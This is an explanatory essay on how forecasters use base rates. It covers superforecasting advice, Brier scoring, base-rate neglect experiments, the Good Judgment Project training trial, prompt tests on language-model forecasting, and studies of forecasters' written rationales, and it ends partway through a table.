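# Base rates in superforecasting and in forecasters' comment threads

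## How forecasters are told to use a base rate

A base rate is how often an outcome occurs in a group of cases or over a past period. Forecasters use it as the starting probability for a forecast. For example, to judge whether a particular finance minister will lose the job this year, a forecaster can first count how often finance ministers lose their jobs in a year, then consider the news about this one.

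The political scientist Philip Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner popularized this advice in *Superforecasting* (2015). Their book draws on a forecasting tournament run from 2011 to 2015 by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, the research arm of the US intelligence agencies. Five teams recruited thousands of volunteers to put probabilities on questions about world events, about 100 questions a year according to *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*, the US government's account of the contest. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won. At the end of each year the project selected the top 2% of its forecasters, called them superforecasters and grouped them in teams, as Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) explain in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*. Much of the book describes how superforecasters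 work. Its vocabulary is now common on Metaculus and Good Judgment Open, public websites where people post probabilities on dated questions and discuss them in comments.

### Terms and scoring

To calculate a base rate, a forecaster needs a reference class, which is a set of similar cases. The Good Judgment Project calls this a comparison class, the C in CHAMPS KNOW, its ten-item training checklist. An outside view is a judgment based on how the cases in a reference class turned out, while an inside view is based on the details, causes and plans of the particular case. In *When Should You Deviate From the Base Rate?*, an essay for Metaculus, Beck complains that forecasters use "outside view" loosely, for anything from a trend line to a hunch about how common something is.

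The tournament's organisers scored forecasts with the Brier score, the sum of the squared gaps between the forecast probabilities and what happened, so lower scores are better. Honner (2023), in *Scoring Rules and the Brier Score*, uses the example of a forecast with a 70% chance of rain and a 30% chance of no rain. If it rains, the two outcomes count as 1 and 0, and the score is (1 − 0.7)² + (0 − 0.3)² = 0.18. If it stays dry, the score is 0.98. A perfect forecast scores 0, a forecast that gives 100% to the wrong outcome scores 2, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.5.

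Some researchers square only the gap for the event itself, as in the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores*. That version runs from 0 to 1 and halves every two-outcome score, giving 0.09 for the rainy day and 0.25 for the constant 50% forecast. The two scales are easy to mix up. Mellers and colleagues illustrate the tournament's rule with a 60% forecast that Bashar al-Assad, then Syria's president, would stay in office. They print a score of 0.16 if he stays, but their own formula gives 0.32.

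Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, calculates that someone who always says 80%, and is right 80% of the time, averages 0.32 on the longer scale, which was roughly the middle of the tournament's field. Doug Lorch, a retired programmer and the best forecaster in the project's second year, scored 0.14.

### Why people need the advice

People who have a description in front of them tend to ignore the base rate, even when someone has just told them what it is. Kahneman and Tversky (1973) showed this in *On the Psychology of Prediction*. They told 85 volunteers that psychologists had interviewed 30 engineers and 70 lawyers and written a short description of each. They told another 86 volunteers that there were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Both groups read the same five descriptions, supposedly drawn at random from the hundred, and judged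 how likely each man was to be an engineer. The experimenters promised a bonus for answers close to those of an expert panel. One description was of Jack, a careful and conservative 45-year-old father of four who has no interest in politics and likes carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles.

The design lets anyone calculate how far apart the two groups should have been. Odds are the chance of a thing divided by the chance of its opposite, and Bayes' rule for revising them is

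posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds.

The base rate gives the prior odds that a man is an engineer, which are 30 to 70 in the lawyer-heavy group and 70 to 30 in the engineer-heavy group. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the description would be for an engineer than for a lawyer. It is the same for both groups, since they read the same text. So the final odds in the engineer-heavy group should have been (70/30) ÷ (30/70), or 5.44, times those in the lawyer-heavy group, however strongly Jack's description suggested either profession. If volunteers in the lawyer-heavy group gave a man a 50% chance of being an engineer, volunteers in the other group should have given him about 84%.

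The actual averages were 50% and 55%. People did understand the proportions, since they typically gave the correct answers, 30% and 70%, for a man about whom they knew nothing. Kahneman and Tversky also described Dick, a married 30-year-old of high ability whom his colleagues like. They wrote the description to carry no information about his profession, yet it led both groups to ignore the base rate and answer 50%.

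People also neglected the base rate when they distrusted the evidence. In another study in the same paper, 114 psychology graduate students read a personality sketch of a student called Tom W. and ranked subjects by how likely he was to be studying them. More than 95% thought computer science was likelier than humanities or education, although a separate group estimated that humanities and education had about three times as many students. The graduate students expected predictions from such sketches to be right only 23% of the time. They broke the statistical rule that a prediction should stay closer to the base rate when the evidence is less reliable.

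Forecasters have a harder job than these volunteers in one respect, because nobody tells them the equivalent of the proportion of engineers. They have to decide what to count, and Tetlock and Gardner's procedure is partly a way to find a question they can answer by counting.

### The procedure

Tetlock and Gardner list the steps in this order: unpack the question, take the outside view, take the inside view, compare the result with other people's views, and combine everything into one precise probability, which the forecaster revises as news comes in. They present this as a rough description of what superforecasters do. Kokotajlo, summarizing the same chapter, adds that a forecaster repeats the steps until another pass no longer seems worth the effort.

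Unpacking a question means breaking it into smaller ones whose answers can be estimated, then combining the estimates. This is called Fermi-style decomposition, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who liked to ask how many piano tuners there are in Chicago. Almost nobody knows the number, but one can calculate an estimate by guessing how many pianos the city has, how often a piano needs tuning, how long a tuning takes and how many hours a tuner works in a year.

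*Ten Commandments for Aspiring Superforecasters*, the appendix to Tetlock and Gardner (2015), describes how Peter Backus, a single man in London, estimated his number of possible partners. He started with about six million Londoners and multiplied by the shares he estimated were women (50%), single (50%), the right age (20%), graduates (26%), attractive to him (5%), likely to find him attractive (5%) and compatible with him (10%). The appendix gives the result as about twenty-six women, but the listed figures multiply to about twenty. Readers can notice this discrepancy only because Backus wrote out his steps. Forecasters rarely do this, but the practical reason to do it is that readers can then check each guess.

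The book's main forecasting example is the death of Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader, in 2004. In 2012 a Swiss laboratory found unnaturally high levels of polonium-210, a radioactive poison, on some of his belongings, and his widow allowed French and Swiss investigators to test the body. The tournament question was whether either inquiry would find elevated polonium in his remains. According to Tetlock and Gardner, whose account Commoncog's *How the Superforecasters Do It* reprints at length, most people immediately switch to the question of whether Israel poisoned Arafat, about which they have opinions. Gardner (2016), in the slides for a talk also called *Superforecasting*, calls this "attribute substitution".

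Taken literally, the question is whether either of two laboratories would find polonium in Arafat's remains. The answer depends first on whether a laboratory could detect polonium, which decays quickly, eight years after a death. It also depends on how likely it is that polonium got there. Israel or a Palestinian rival could have poisoned Arafat, or someone could have planted polonium on the remains afterwards. Israel's intentions matter only to the first of these explanations. Having two laboratories also raises the probability, since a positive result from either would be enough.

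The next step is to take the outside view. In the book's simplest example, the reader gets many details about a family, the Renzettis, and has to guess whether they own a pet. Superforecasters would first look up what percentage of American households own one. The figure is about 62%, so they would start there and adjust up or down based on the details about the family. The economist Bryan Caplan, who quotes the passage on Econlib (2015), goes further than Tetlock and Gardner. He thinks most people would forecast better if they gave up the news and relied on base rates alone.

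Arafat's case has no such statistic. Tetlock and Gardner reason that investigators exhume a famous body only when there are serious grounds for suspicion, so the chance of finding poison must be well above zero, say at least 20%. If the evidence were overwhelming, it would have come out before the burial, so the chance is at most 80%. They start from the midpoint, 50%. This is a weak outside view, and it would not meet Beck's standard of a frequency within an actual reference class, because nothing has been counted. But it keeps the forecaster from starting near 0% or 100%. One team in the tournament agreed early on that polonium's rapid decay made detection virtually impossible, and did badly on the question. Devyn Duffy, a member of the team, wrote afterwards that they should have asked an expert.

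Tetlock and Gardner's appendix uses Larry Summers, the economist and former US Treasury secretary, as an example of someone taking an outside view of other people. Employees tend to underestimate how long a project will take, often by a factor of two or three. According to his former employee Greg Mankiw, Summers doubled any estimate his staff gave him and moved it up to the next unit of time, so that one hour became two days and two days became four weeks. The correction is a joke, and far larger than a factor of three, but it is based on how such estimates usually turn out rather than on the employee's plan. Tetlock and Gardner add that Summers would change the correction for an employee who astonished him by delivering on time.

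Tetlock and Gardner advise forecasters to take the outside view before the inside view because of anchoring. People tend to estimate by starting with a number and adjusting it, usually by too little, so a bad first number produces a bad estimate. If the first number comes from a gripping story about the case, the forecast stays too close to that story. On this argument, forecasters will adjust too little whichever view they start from, and a base rate is usually the safer starting point. By the same reasoning, a forecaster who starts from a poor base rate will probably stay too close to it.

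After setting a base rate, the forecaster turns to the inside view, which is a set of hypotheses to investigate. Bill Flack, a superforecaster who worked on the Arafat question, listed the ways the answer could be yes. For Israel to have poisoned Arafat, it must have had or been able to get polonium, wanted him dead badly enough to take a large risk, and had a way to give him the poison. A forecaster can look for evidence on each condition separately, then do the same for the next hypothesis.

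Then the forecaster looks at what others think, including teammates, experts and prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes and the price serves as a probability. A forecaster can do some of this alone. Tetlock and Gardner cite research in which people assumed their first estimate was wrong, thought about why, and made a second one. Combining the two estimates improved accuracy almost as much as adding another person's estimate. The final judgment can be informal. One superforecaster, asking whether Saudi Arabia would agree to cut oil production in November 2014, weighed three considerations that pointed different ways and concluded, "Feels no-ish, 80%."

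The last step is updating. Superforecasters revise their forecasts more often than other people do, mostly in small steps, such as from 40% to 35%, but they make large changes when the evidence is strong. Some time after Flack's first forecast, the Swiss team announced a delay for further testing. Flack had learned that polonium in a body can also come from naturally occurring lead, and that ruling this out takes time, so the delay suggested that the team had found something. It could also have meant nothing, so he raised his forecast only to 65%. The Swiss team did find polonium. Flack's Brier score for the question was 0.36, much better than most. A steady 65% would have scored about 0.25, but his score also included his earlier, lower forecasts.

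### From a frequency to a probability

The base rate for pet ownership is already a percentage, but many forecasting questions are about whether an occasional event will happen before a deadline. For these, the forecaster has to convert the number of such events in past years into a probability for the period the question covers.

Here is an invented example. Some type of event has happened 6 times in the past 30 years, and a question asks whether it will happen in the next three months. The rate is 6/30, or 0.2 a year, and three months is a quarter of a year, so the expected number of events in the window is 0.05. If events arrive independently at a constant average rate, the chance of seeing none is exp(−0.05), and the chance of at least one is

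1 − exp(−0.05) = 0.049, or about 4.9%.

Over three months, dividing the yearly rate by four gives nearly the same answer as the formula. Over ten years, multiplying the yearly rate by ten gives 2, which is the expected number of events rather than a probability, while the formula gives 86%.

Now suppose a piece of news arrives that is twice as likely to appear if the event is coming as if it is not, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2. The prior odds are 0.049/0.951, or about 0.0515. Doubling them gives 0.103, or a probability of about 9.3%. Evidence of the same strength raises a high probability by a smaller factor. A detail twice as common among pet owners as among other households would raise the probability that the Renzettis have a pet from 62% to about 77%.

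The constant rate is a strong assumption. It fails if the six events all came in one bad decade, if one event tends to set off another, or if the events follow a schedule, as elections do. Beck gives the example of missile tests. If North Korea had tested an intercontinental missile in 5% of the past 50 years, 5% would be a reasonable baseline for next year, but a test is a political decision, so its true chance could be different. Beck also warns that a base rate of zero is rarely sensible. A common remedy, the rule of succession, adds one imaginary year with the event and one without, so no events in 30 years gives a rate of 1/32, or about 3%.

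Even a rough sense of a question's time window makes a difference. When Mellers asked forecasters about the fall of the Assad regime, most gave about 40% whether the question allowed three months or six. Superforecasters gave 15% for three months and 24% for six. At a constant rate, a 15% chance over three months implies about 28% over six, which is close to the superforecasters' answer. A 40% chance over three months implies 64% over six, well above the 40% or so that most forecasters gave.

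Very few superforecasters seem to have reached their estimates with a formula. Tetlock and Gardner write that superforecasters know about Bayes' theorem but "rarely crunch the numbers so explicitly". They give the example of Tim Minto, a top performer who made hundreds of updated forecasts without once using the theorem. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) gives the same impression of superforecasters as a group. By contrast, AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (2019), a summary page that accompanies Kokotajlo's post, says that superforecasters often make explicit Bayesian calculations. Tetlock and Gardner's own account is the better guide here, and it describes people who weigh old and new evidence by feel, in roughly the right proportions.

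### How strictly to follow the steps

Forecasters still have to judge how far to move from the base rate. In the invented example, the likelihood ratio of 2 determined the size of the move, but in practice a forecaster has to guess that ratio. Beck's test for a large move is whether the underlying conditions have changed dramatically, and he illustrates it with his own failure. US inflation had passed 5% in 15 of the previous 73 years and in none of the last 30, which suggested a chance between 0% and 20%. But nothing like the COVID-19 pandemic had happened in those years, and Beck missed the surge in inflation because he stayed close to the historical figures.

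One reader of the appendix, commenting below an online transcript, called it useless because most of its advice is to balance two extremes, with too little guidance on where the right balance lies. Tetlock and Gardner more or less concede this. Their eleventh commandment is not to treat the other ten as commandments, and they quote the Prussian general Helmuth von Moltke on the impossibility of binding rules when no two cases are exactly the same. Instead, they recommend practice with clear feedback, in which a forecaster makes many forecasts, scores them, and reviews where the reasoning went wrong. The Good Judgment Project also tried teaching the steps directly in a course of about an hour, which it tested in a randomised trial.

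## Experiments that teach people or AI models to use base rates

### The Good Judgment Project's training trial

The Good Judgment Project tested its training in the tournament, on the same questions about world events that its other forecasters answered. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports the results for all four years. A 2014 paper by Mellers and colleagues covered the first two.

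New volunteers filled in a survey that included tests of reasoning and numeracy. The project then randomly assigned them to training or a control group. People who returned for another year stayed in the same group, except the most accurate 2% of each group, who left to become superforecasters. In the last two years, about 83% of the volunteers were men, their average age was 41, and two-thirds said they had completed some graduate education. The results therefore apply most directly to well-educated people who forecast as a hobby.

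The training never took more than an hour. In the first year the project tried two separate courses. One taught probabilistic reasoning under the acronym CHAMP, which stood for comparison classes, historical trends, averaging, mathematical models and predictable biases. The other taught forecasters to think in scenarios by questioning their views and assumptions, identifying the main causes at work and imagining the best and worst cases. It resembled the training that intelligence agencies already gave their analysts, and it had no lesson on base rates. The project merged the courses in the second year. In the third it added short quizzes and lessons on politics, such as who holds power and what they want, and the course became CHAMPS KNOW.

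Chang and colleagues cite the 2002 US intelligence estimate that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction as an example of a forecast that lacked a comparison class. At the time of the invasion, about 4% of the world's countries had nuclear weapons or were suspected of having them. Including chemical and biological weapons raised the figure to about 13%, and to 17% among countries in the Middle East. The analysts called Iraqi weapons highly probable without discussing any such base rate. Evidence about Iraq could have justified a forecast well above 17%, but Chang and colleagues think such a large gap between the forecast and the base rate should have made the analysts pause.

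The forecasters chose which questions to answer and could change their answers at any time. The project calculated a Brier score, from 0 to 2, for every day a question was open, and averaged the daily scores. People who pick easy questions get better scores, so for the statistical tests the researchers measured how far each forecaster's score was from the average score on the same question. They included only people who had tried more than 30 questions that year.

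| Year | Training | Forecasters (trained, control) | Mean Brier score (trained, control) | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Probability | 119, 152 | 0.38, 0.42 | 10% |
| 1 | Scenario | 113, 152 | 0.38, 0.42 | 11% |
| 2 | Merged course | 205, 194 | 0.34, 0.39 | 12% |
| 3 | CHAMPS KNOW | 97, 116 | 0.32, 0.34 | 6% |
| 4 | CHAMPS KNOW | 102, 131 | 0.35, 0.38 | 7% |

All of these differences are statistically significant, though the last two less strongly. Chang and colleagues give the range as 6 to 11% in their abstract, which leaves out the 12% in year 2. Their text also swaps the two groups' results for year 4, which would mean training made people worse. The figures used here come from their table and fit the 7% improvement they report.

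The gain is modest. A forecaster who always said 70% and was right 70% of the time would average a score of 0.42. For a score of 0.38, both percentages would be between 74% and 75%. But the training took only an hour, and its effect lasted. In every year, the trained forecasters were more accurate than the controls at both the start and the end of the nine-month tournament.

The evidence is weaker for people taking the course for the first time after year 1. Among these newcomers, the improvement was 10% in year 2, 3% in year 3 and 7% in year 4. None of these differences was statistically significant on its own, though the groups were small. Returning forecasters who had trained beat returning controls by 13% in year 2 and 9% in year 3. Repeating the course may have helped them, or the people who got the most out of the training may have been the most likely to return.

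### Why the trial cannot single out base rates

The trial shows that the training as a whole improved accuracy, but not how much of the improvement came from base rates, because comparison classes were one of five items in the training in the first year and one of ten by the third.

The first-year comparison is the closest the trial comes to separating them, and it shows no advantage for base rates. Scenario training is mostly practice in the inside view, yet people who took it did as well as those who learned about comparison classes. If each course had helped for its own reasons, one would expect the merged course to have done clearly better than either, but its 12% was hardly more than the 10% and 11% of the year before. This fits better with the idea that both courses helped through something they shared, such as their warnings about bias, although the questions and many of the forecasters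 had changed by then.

The control group took no substitute course, so some of the gain could also come from taking any course at all. Trained forecasters do not seem to have worked harder than the controls. In year 4 they spent 3.7 hours a week on forecasting and writing explanations, and the controls spent 4.1 hours, but the difference was not significant.

Trained forecasters did update their forecasts more often. In year 1 they made 1.58 forecasts per question against the controls' 1.35, and in year 3 they made 4.27 against 1.90. Frequent updates use newer information, which should improve the score whether or not the first forecast started from a base rate. Chang and colleagues estimated how much of the training effect came from frequent updating. In years 1 and 3 it accounted for about 0.02 on their standardised measure, where the full gaps between trained and control forecasters were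 0.12 and 0.09. They found no significant effect in the other two years. So most of the gain came from something other than frequent updating. Separate analyses of the tournament data found that training reduced overconfidence, but either using base rates or simply being warned against overconfidence can do that.

The researchers designed the training to "find what works in order to win", and they write that they did not try to isolate the effect of each principle. Their evidence for comparison classes in particular is a correlation, based on boxes that trained forecasters ticked in year 4 to describe their reasoning. They call for tournaments or laboratory experiments that test the principles one at a time.

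In some of the older studies they cite, teaching people to forecast from a reference class reduced their neglect of base rates more than pointing out the bias did. The comparison-class lesson therefore plausibly contributed something. These studies don't show how much a forecaster gains on a question about a war or an election, where finding a suitable reference class is a large part of the work.

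### Base-rate instructions for language models

A researcher can test the effect of an instruction on a language model by adding it to the prompt, keeping everything else the same and comparing the answers. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, including Tetlock and Mellers, did this with 38 prompts in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025). The control prompt only asked for a probability, and the other 37 added or changed an instruction. Four models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 405B) each answered 100 yes-or-no questions with every prompt. The questions came from ForecastBench, a public test of AI forecasting, and their outcomes became known in December 2024, after the models' training data ended.

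The "Base Rate First" prompt is almost a summary of Tetlock and Gardner's procedure. The table shows its result and those of four related prompts. The results are changes in Brier score, on the scale from 0 to 1, so a negative number means the prompt improved accuracy.

| Prompt | What it asked the model to do | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency-Based Reasoning | Say in how many of 100 similar cases the event would occur | −0.014 |
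| Base Rate First | Start from the historical frequency, then adjust | −0.011 |
| Multiple Reference Classes | Estimate a rate for several classes and weight them by relevance | −0.004 |
| Fermi Estimate | Break the question into parts, estimate each and combine them | +0.008 |
| Bayesian Reasoning | Start from a prior and update it for each piece of information | +0.030 |

The models' average scores were between 0.21 and 0.23, so 0.011 is an improvement of about 5%. That is close to the smaller gains in the human trial, but the improvement could easily be luck.

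Schoenegger and colleagues write in their abstract that references to base rates bring "slight benefits". Taken alone, the result for Base Rate First has a p-value of about 0.04, meaning that a prompt with no effect would produce a difference at least this large about 4% of the time. But the researchers compared 37 prompts with the control, so about two would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance even if none had any effect.

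To allow for this, the researchers used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and multiplies each by the number of tests (here 37) divided by its rank. Frequency-Based Reasoning had the third smallest p-value, about 0.010, so its corrected value is 0.010 × 37/3, or roughly 0.13. The corrected value for Base Rate First is 0.25. Neither is below 0.05, so neither result is significant after the correction. The paper reports a higher adjusted value, 0.774, for both prompts, apparently because the researchers applied the correction twice.

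The claim of a slight benefit rests on a second, simpler analysis, in which the effects of both prompts do remain significant after correction. That analysis wrongly treats the nearly 400 answers to each prompt as independent, when four models answered the same 100 questions. An instruction that suits one question may improve all four models' answers to it. The main analysis accounts for this, and Schoenegger and colleagues describe it as more robust.

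The harm from the Bayesian prompt is much clearer, and it remains statistically significant after correction in both analyses. This doesn't fit a simple account in which starting from a base rate improves forecasts, because the prompt also tells the model to begin with a probability based on historical data or general knowledge. Unlike Base Rate First, it asks for a new probability after each piece of information. Schoenegger and colleagues suspect that the models were imitating the form of Bayesian updating without being able to do it.

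The Bayesian prompt also produced the boldest forecasts, on average 20 percentage points from 50%, compared with 13 for the control. Bold forecasts tend to worsen the score of a forecaster who knows little. Moving from 63% to 70% improves the score by 0.047 if the event happens and worsens it by 0.093 if it does not, so the move helps on average only if the event happens about two-thirds of the time or more. Boldness cannot fully explain why the Bayesian prompt made forecasts worse, though, because Base Rate First also made them bolder, by a smaller amount, without making them worse.

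In a second study, the researchers combined the more promising instructions into longer prompts and added prompts from other sources. They tested 18 prompts on the same 100 questions and included two models trained to reason before answering, o1 and o1-mini. No prompt significantly improved accuracy after correction, even in the simpler analysis. Base Rate First combined with an instruction to think step by step changed the score by 0.000 in the main analysis, and combined with Frequency-Based Reasoning it improved the score by 0.004. The second study should have favored these instructions, because the researchers had chosen them for doing well on the same questions. The benefit shrank anyway, which is a good reason to think much of it was chance. The only significant effect in the main analysis was harmful, and it came from a prompt written by superforecasters that had the model revise its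 odds under several imagined conditions.

The experiment was in some ways a hard test of base rates. The prompts supplied no news or data, so a model had to recall the frequency of similar events from its training. For some questions, a base rate would also have been little help. One asked whether a French airport would be warmer on 15 December than a week earlier, which presumably happens about half the time. All six models are now out of date. A newer system that can search for past cases might make better use of the same instruction, or might look for a base rate without being told to.

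Developers have nevertheless copied the advice given to human forecasters into their prompts. The second study tested one such prompt, "Mandatory Probability + Base Rate Fallback", adapted from earlier work on AI forecasting, and it made no significant difference. Other prompts tell models that they are superforecasters. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, used one that also asked them to consider what could move the forecast up or down. Schoenegger and colleagues had tried a short and a long version of the superforecaster role, and neither changed the score by more than 0.002. When Lu instead had models write a script in which Tetlock and the statistician Nate Silver discuss the outcome, the Brier score of OpenAI's o3 worsened from 0.135 to 0.199.

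By late 2026 the best AI forecasters were about level with skilled humans. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July, reports that several systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on that benchmark, though the human forecasts in the comparison date from 2024. Metaculus has people and bots answer the same questions at the same time. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports that ten Metaculus professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots that summer by 0.26 points per question, a statistically insignificant difference. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

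On ForecastBench, AI systems caught up first on questions generated from economic and other data series. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that models have an advantage on these questions because answering them involves looking up a lot of data and establishing base rates. The top system in July, from the company Cassi AI, also breaks each question into smaller ones and searches for current information on them before several models forecast. The leaderboard ranks complete systems, so it doesn't measure how much the base rates or the smaller questions contribute.

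## What forecasters' written explanations show about base rates

In 2019, forecasters in another tournament run by the US intelligence agencies' research arm predicted whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer-range ballistic missile between 20 June and 30 September. One forecaster wrote that Kim Jong Un "goes to great lengths" to get attention when he feels ignored. Another wrote that the last known launch of such a missile was in 2017. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues contrast these explanations as examples of the inside view and the outside view in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*. The final version of the paper appeared in 2022 as *What do forecasting rationales reveal about thinking patterns of top geopolitical forecasters?*

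A forecaster can estimate a probability from the date of the last launch. The time from the start of 2018 to 20 June 2019 covers about five periods as long as the one in the question, and none of them had a launch. The rule of succession then gives a probability of 1/7, or about 14%. Including 2017, when North Korea tested several of these missiles, would give a higher figure.

Karvetski and colleagues expect forecasters who think this way to do better over many questions, though they accept that insight into an unusual leader will sometimes beat a crude reference class. Researchers can test that expectation by comparing forecasters' scores with their rationales, the written explanations they post with their probabilities.

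### The boxes forecasters ticked

In the Good Judgment Project's fourth year, trained forecasters could tick boxes to show which of the ten CHAMPS KNOW items they had used in an explanation. Chang and colleagues collected 6,714 explanations from these forecasters. The forecasters ticked at least one box on 69% of them, but ticked comparison classes on only 580, or about 9% of the total.

| Box ticked | Explanations | Mean Brier score |
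|---|---|---|
| Comparison classes | 580 | 0.17 |
| Mathematical and statistical models | 453 | 0.26 |
| Choosing where to spend effort | 330 | 0.26 |
| Knowing the power players | 1,506 | 0.36 |
| Hunting for the right information | 2,992 | 0.38 |
| Other perspectives | 531 | 0.63 |
| Post-mortem analysis | 88 | 1.04 |
| No box | 2,087 | 0.37 |
| Control group, which had no boxes | 6,622 | 0.49 |

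Comparison classes had the best mean score by a wide margin and were the only item Chang and colleagues found to be significantly associated with better accuracy. A forecaster who always says 91% and is right 91% of the time averages about 0.17. The control group's 0.49 is hardly better than the score from answering 50% to every question.

Some of this gap probably comes from differences in the questions. Base rates are easiest to cite when something almost never happens, and forecasters also tend to get good scores on those questions. A forecaster who gives the exact true probability will average 0.095 on events with a 5% chance and 0.48 on events with a 40% chance. People who ticked the comparison-class box mainly on rare-event questions would therefore look skilled even if they had learned nothing from the base rate that other forecasters didn't know.

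Adjusting each score for its question's difficulty would help with this problem. The control mean of 0.49 is almost certainly an ordinary Brier score, although Chang and colleagues label the scores as standardised. Standardised scores are centred near zero, and the control group's standardised average that year was −0.01.

The post-mortem result is a reason not to read the table as a ranking of methods. Chang and colleagues explain the poor score by noting that forecasters usually write post-mortems after a forecast has gone badly. Their significance test also treats every explanation as independent, although one person could write dozens. A few accurate and prolific forecasters who liked the comparison-class box could therefore have strongly affected the result.

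### Detecting base rates from the words

People's reports of how they reasoned are often inaccurate, so Karvetski and colleagues built a classifier to detect comparison classes in the text itself. For each of 100 questions from the 2019 tournament, they chose one rationale with a comparison class and one without. Pairing rationales from the same question kept the classifier from treating a word such as "gold" as a sign of a comparison class just because people often cite past prices when they forecast the price of gold.

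The program was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It used counts of common words, and the most useful words included "year", "last", "past", "average" and "below". For each new rationale, it estimated the probability that the text contained a comparison class.

To validate the classifier, one of the researchers graded 332 other rationales from 0 to 3 without seeing its scores. The grades and scores correlated at .52, which means that each accounts for about 27% of the variation in the other. That is good enough to compare large groups of rationales, but the classifier will score many individual ones wrongly. It also doesn't measure whether a reference class is suitable. Another forecaster on the missile question cited North Korea's launches that May and concluded that more tests were likely, but the ballistic missile among them was short-range and would not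 have counted.

Karvetski and colleagues first applied the classifier to rationales from 485 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They measured accuracy against a consensus forecast for the same question on the same day, which removes most of the advantage of choosing easy questions. Forecasters whose rationales had higher comparison-class scores tended to be more accurate. The correlation was .18, which means the scores accounted for about 3% of the variation in accuracy.

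Length accounts for some of that. Longer rationales contain more of the words the classifier looks for, and the correlation between its score and word count was above .70. Word count had its own correlation of .12 with accuracy. Taking the overlap as exactly .70, the correlation that remains when length is held constant is

(0.18 − 0.12 × 0.70) / √((1 − 0.12²)(1 − 0.70²)) ≈ 0.14.

So most of the association remains, but it is small.

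In the Good Judgment Project's data the correlation was higher, at .32. This sample had 1,948 forecaster-years (someone who took part in two years counts twice), and the researchers again adjusted the scores for question difficulty. No other text feature they measured had a higher correlation with accuracy. In the fourth year, when they could also compare the classifier with the tick boxes, the classifier's correlation with accuracy was .33 and that of the boxes was .15. Forecasters who ticked the box more often were therefore still somewhat more accurate after the adjustment for difficulty. The two measures correlated at only .29 with each other.

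The .32 correlation probably overstates how much base rates contribute to accuracy, because the sample combines very different groups. In year 4, superforecasters wrote an average of 83 words per rationale and scored well above average, while untrained people working alone wrote 28 words and scored slightly below average. Selection and teamwork would have made superforecasters more accurate whether or not they used comparison classes. The Mechanical Turk forecasters were not divided into such groups, which may be one reason their correlation was lower.

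An experiment within the tournament suggests that forecasters can write more about base rates to please a judge without making better forecasts. In year 4, the project told some trained forecasters that it would judge them by how well their rationales followed CHAMPS KNOW. Karvetski and colleagues estimate that this added about 21 words to a rationale and, after adjusting for length, raised the comparison-class score by 0.02, the same increase that training produced. But they found only a weak gain in accuracy, less than half that from training. Forecasters judged purely on their reasoning did no better than other trained forecasters, whether they worked alone or in teams.

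Zong, Ritter and Hovy (2020), in *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text*, studied rationales from Good Judgment Open. They compared the 500 most accurate of 2,284 users with the 500 least accurate, after adjusting for question difficulty. In one of their examples, a forecaster gave a 5% chance that Kim Jong Un would visit Seoul before October 2019, explaining that no North Korean leader had been there since the Korean War.

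The better forecasters used more words about the past, such as "ago", and fewer about the present and future, such as "now" and "soon". They also used more numbers and wrote longer explanations, averaging 69 words and punctuation marks compared with 47. The differences in numbers and in words about the present and future were still significant after the researchers corrected for making 30 comparisons. The difference in words about the past had a p-value below 0.01 but was not significant after the correction.

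This evidence about base rates is indirect, because someone who writes about the past may be telling a story about it rather than counting cases. Zong and colleagues come from outside the Good Judgment Project, while Tetlock is an author of all the other studies in this section and Mellers of two. Researchers can test their own advice fairly, but the evidence is more useful because outsiders found a similar pattern using a different site and method.

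### Sixty patterns scored by a language model

A language model can follow an argument to some extent, which a classifier that counts words cannot do. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to score 55,463 rationales from the Good Judgment Project for sixty patterns of reasoning. They gave each pattern a score of 0 for no sign, 1 for some evidence or 2 for clear evidence. They included only yes-or-no questions, each person's first rationale on a question, and rationales of at least ten words. They publicly recorded their main hypotheses before scoring the full sample, which left less room to pick favorable results afterwards.

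Statistical reasoning appeared in 19% of the rationales. The definition covers any use of past occurrences or data, so the share that used an actual base rate must be lower. Causal reasoning, in which the forecaster identifies something that will influence the outcome, appeared in 77%. Fermi-style decomposition, in which the forecaster breaks a question into parts, appeared in less than 1%. The researchers dropped it from the analysis along with nine other rare patterns, so their results can't show whether it improves accuracy.

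The median rationale had 35 words, which leaves little room for a calculation. A forecaster might look up a base rate, adjust it because of the news and then write only about the news. The model would score that rationale as an inside view. Another forecaster might start with a hunch and add a precedent to justify it. Karvetski and colleagues acknowledge both problems, which affect every study of rationales. The low figure for statistical reasoning shows that forecasters seldom write about base rates, but they may use base rates more often than they mention them.

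The researchers combined the fifty remaining patterns into one score, using a form of regression that drops predictors that add little. The score correlated .19 with the accuracy of single forecasts and .51 with a forecaster's accuracy over a season. The table gives the coefficients for the patterns closest to base rates and, for comparison, two others. A positive coefficient means that forecasts or forecasters with more of the pattern were more accurate, holding the other patterns constant.

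| Pattern | What the model looked for | Single forecasts | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast and Rationale Align | A probability that fits the explanation | 0.023 | 0.046 |
| Statistical Reasoning | Past occurrences or data, including base rates | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Analogies | A comparison with another event or question | dropped | dropped |
| Causal Reasoning | A specific influence on the outcome | −0.003 | −0.010 |
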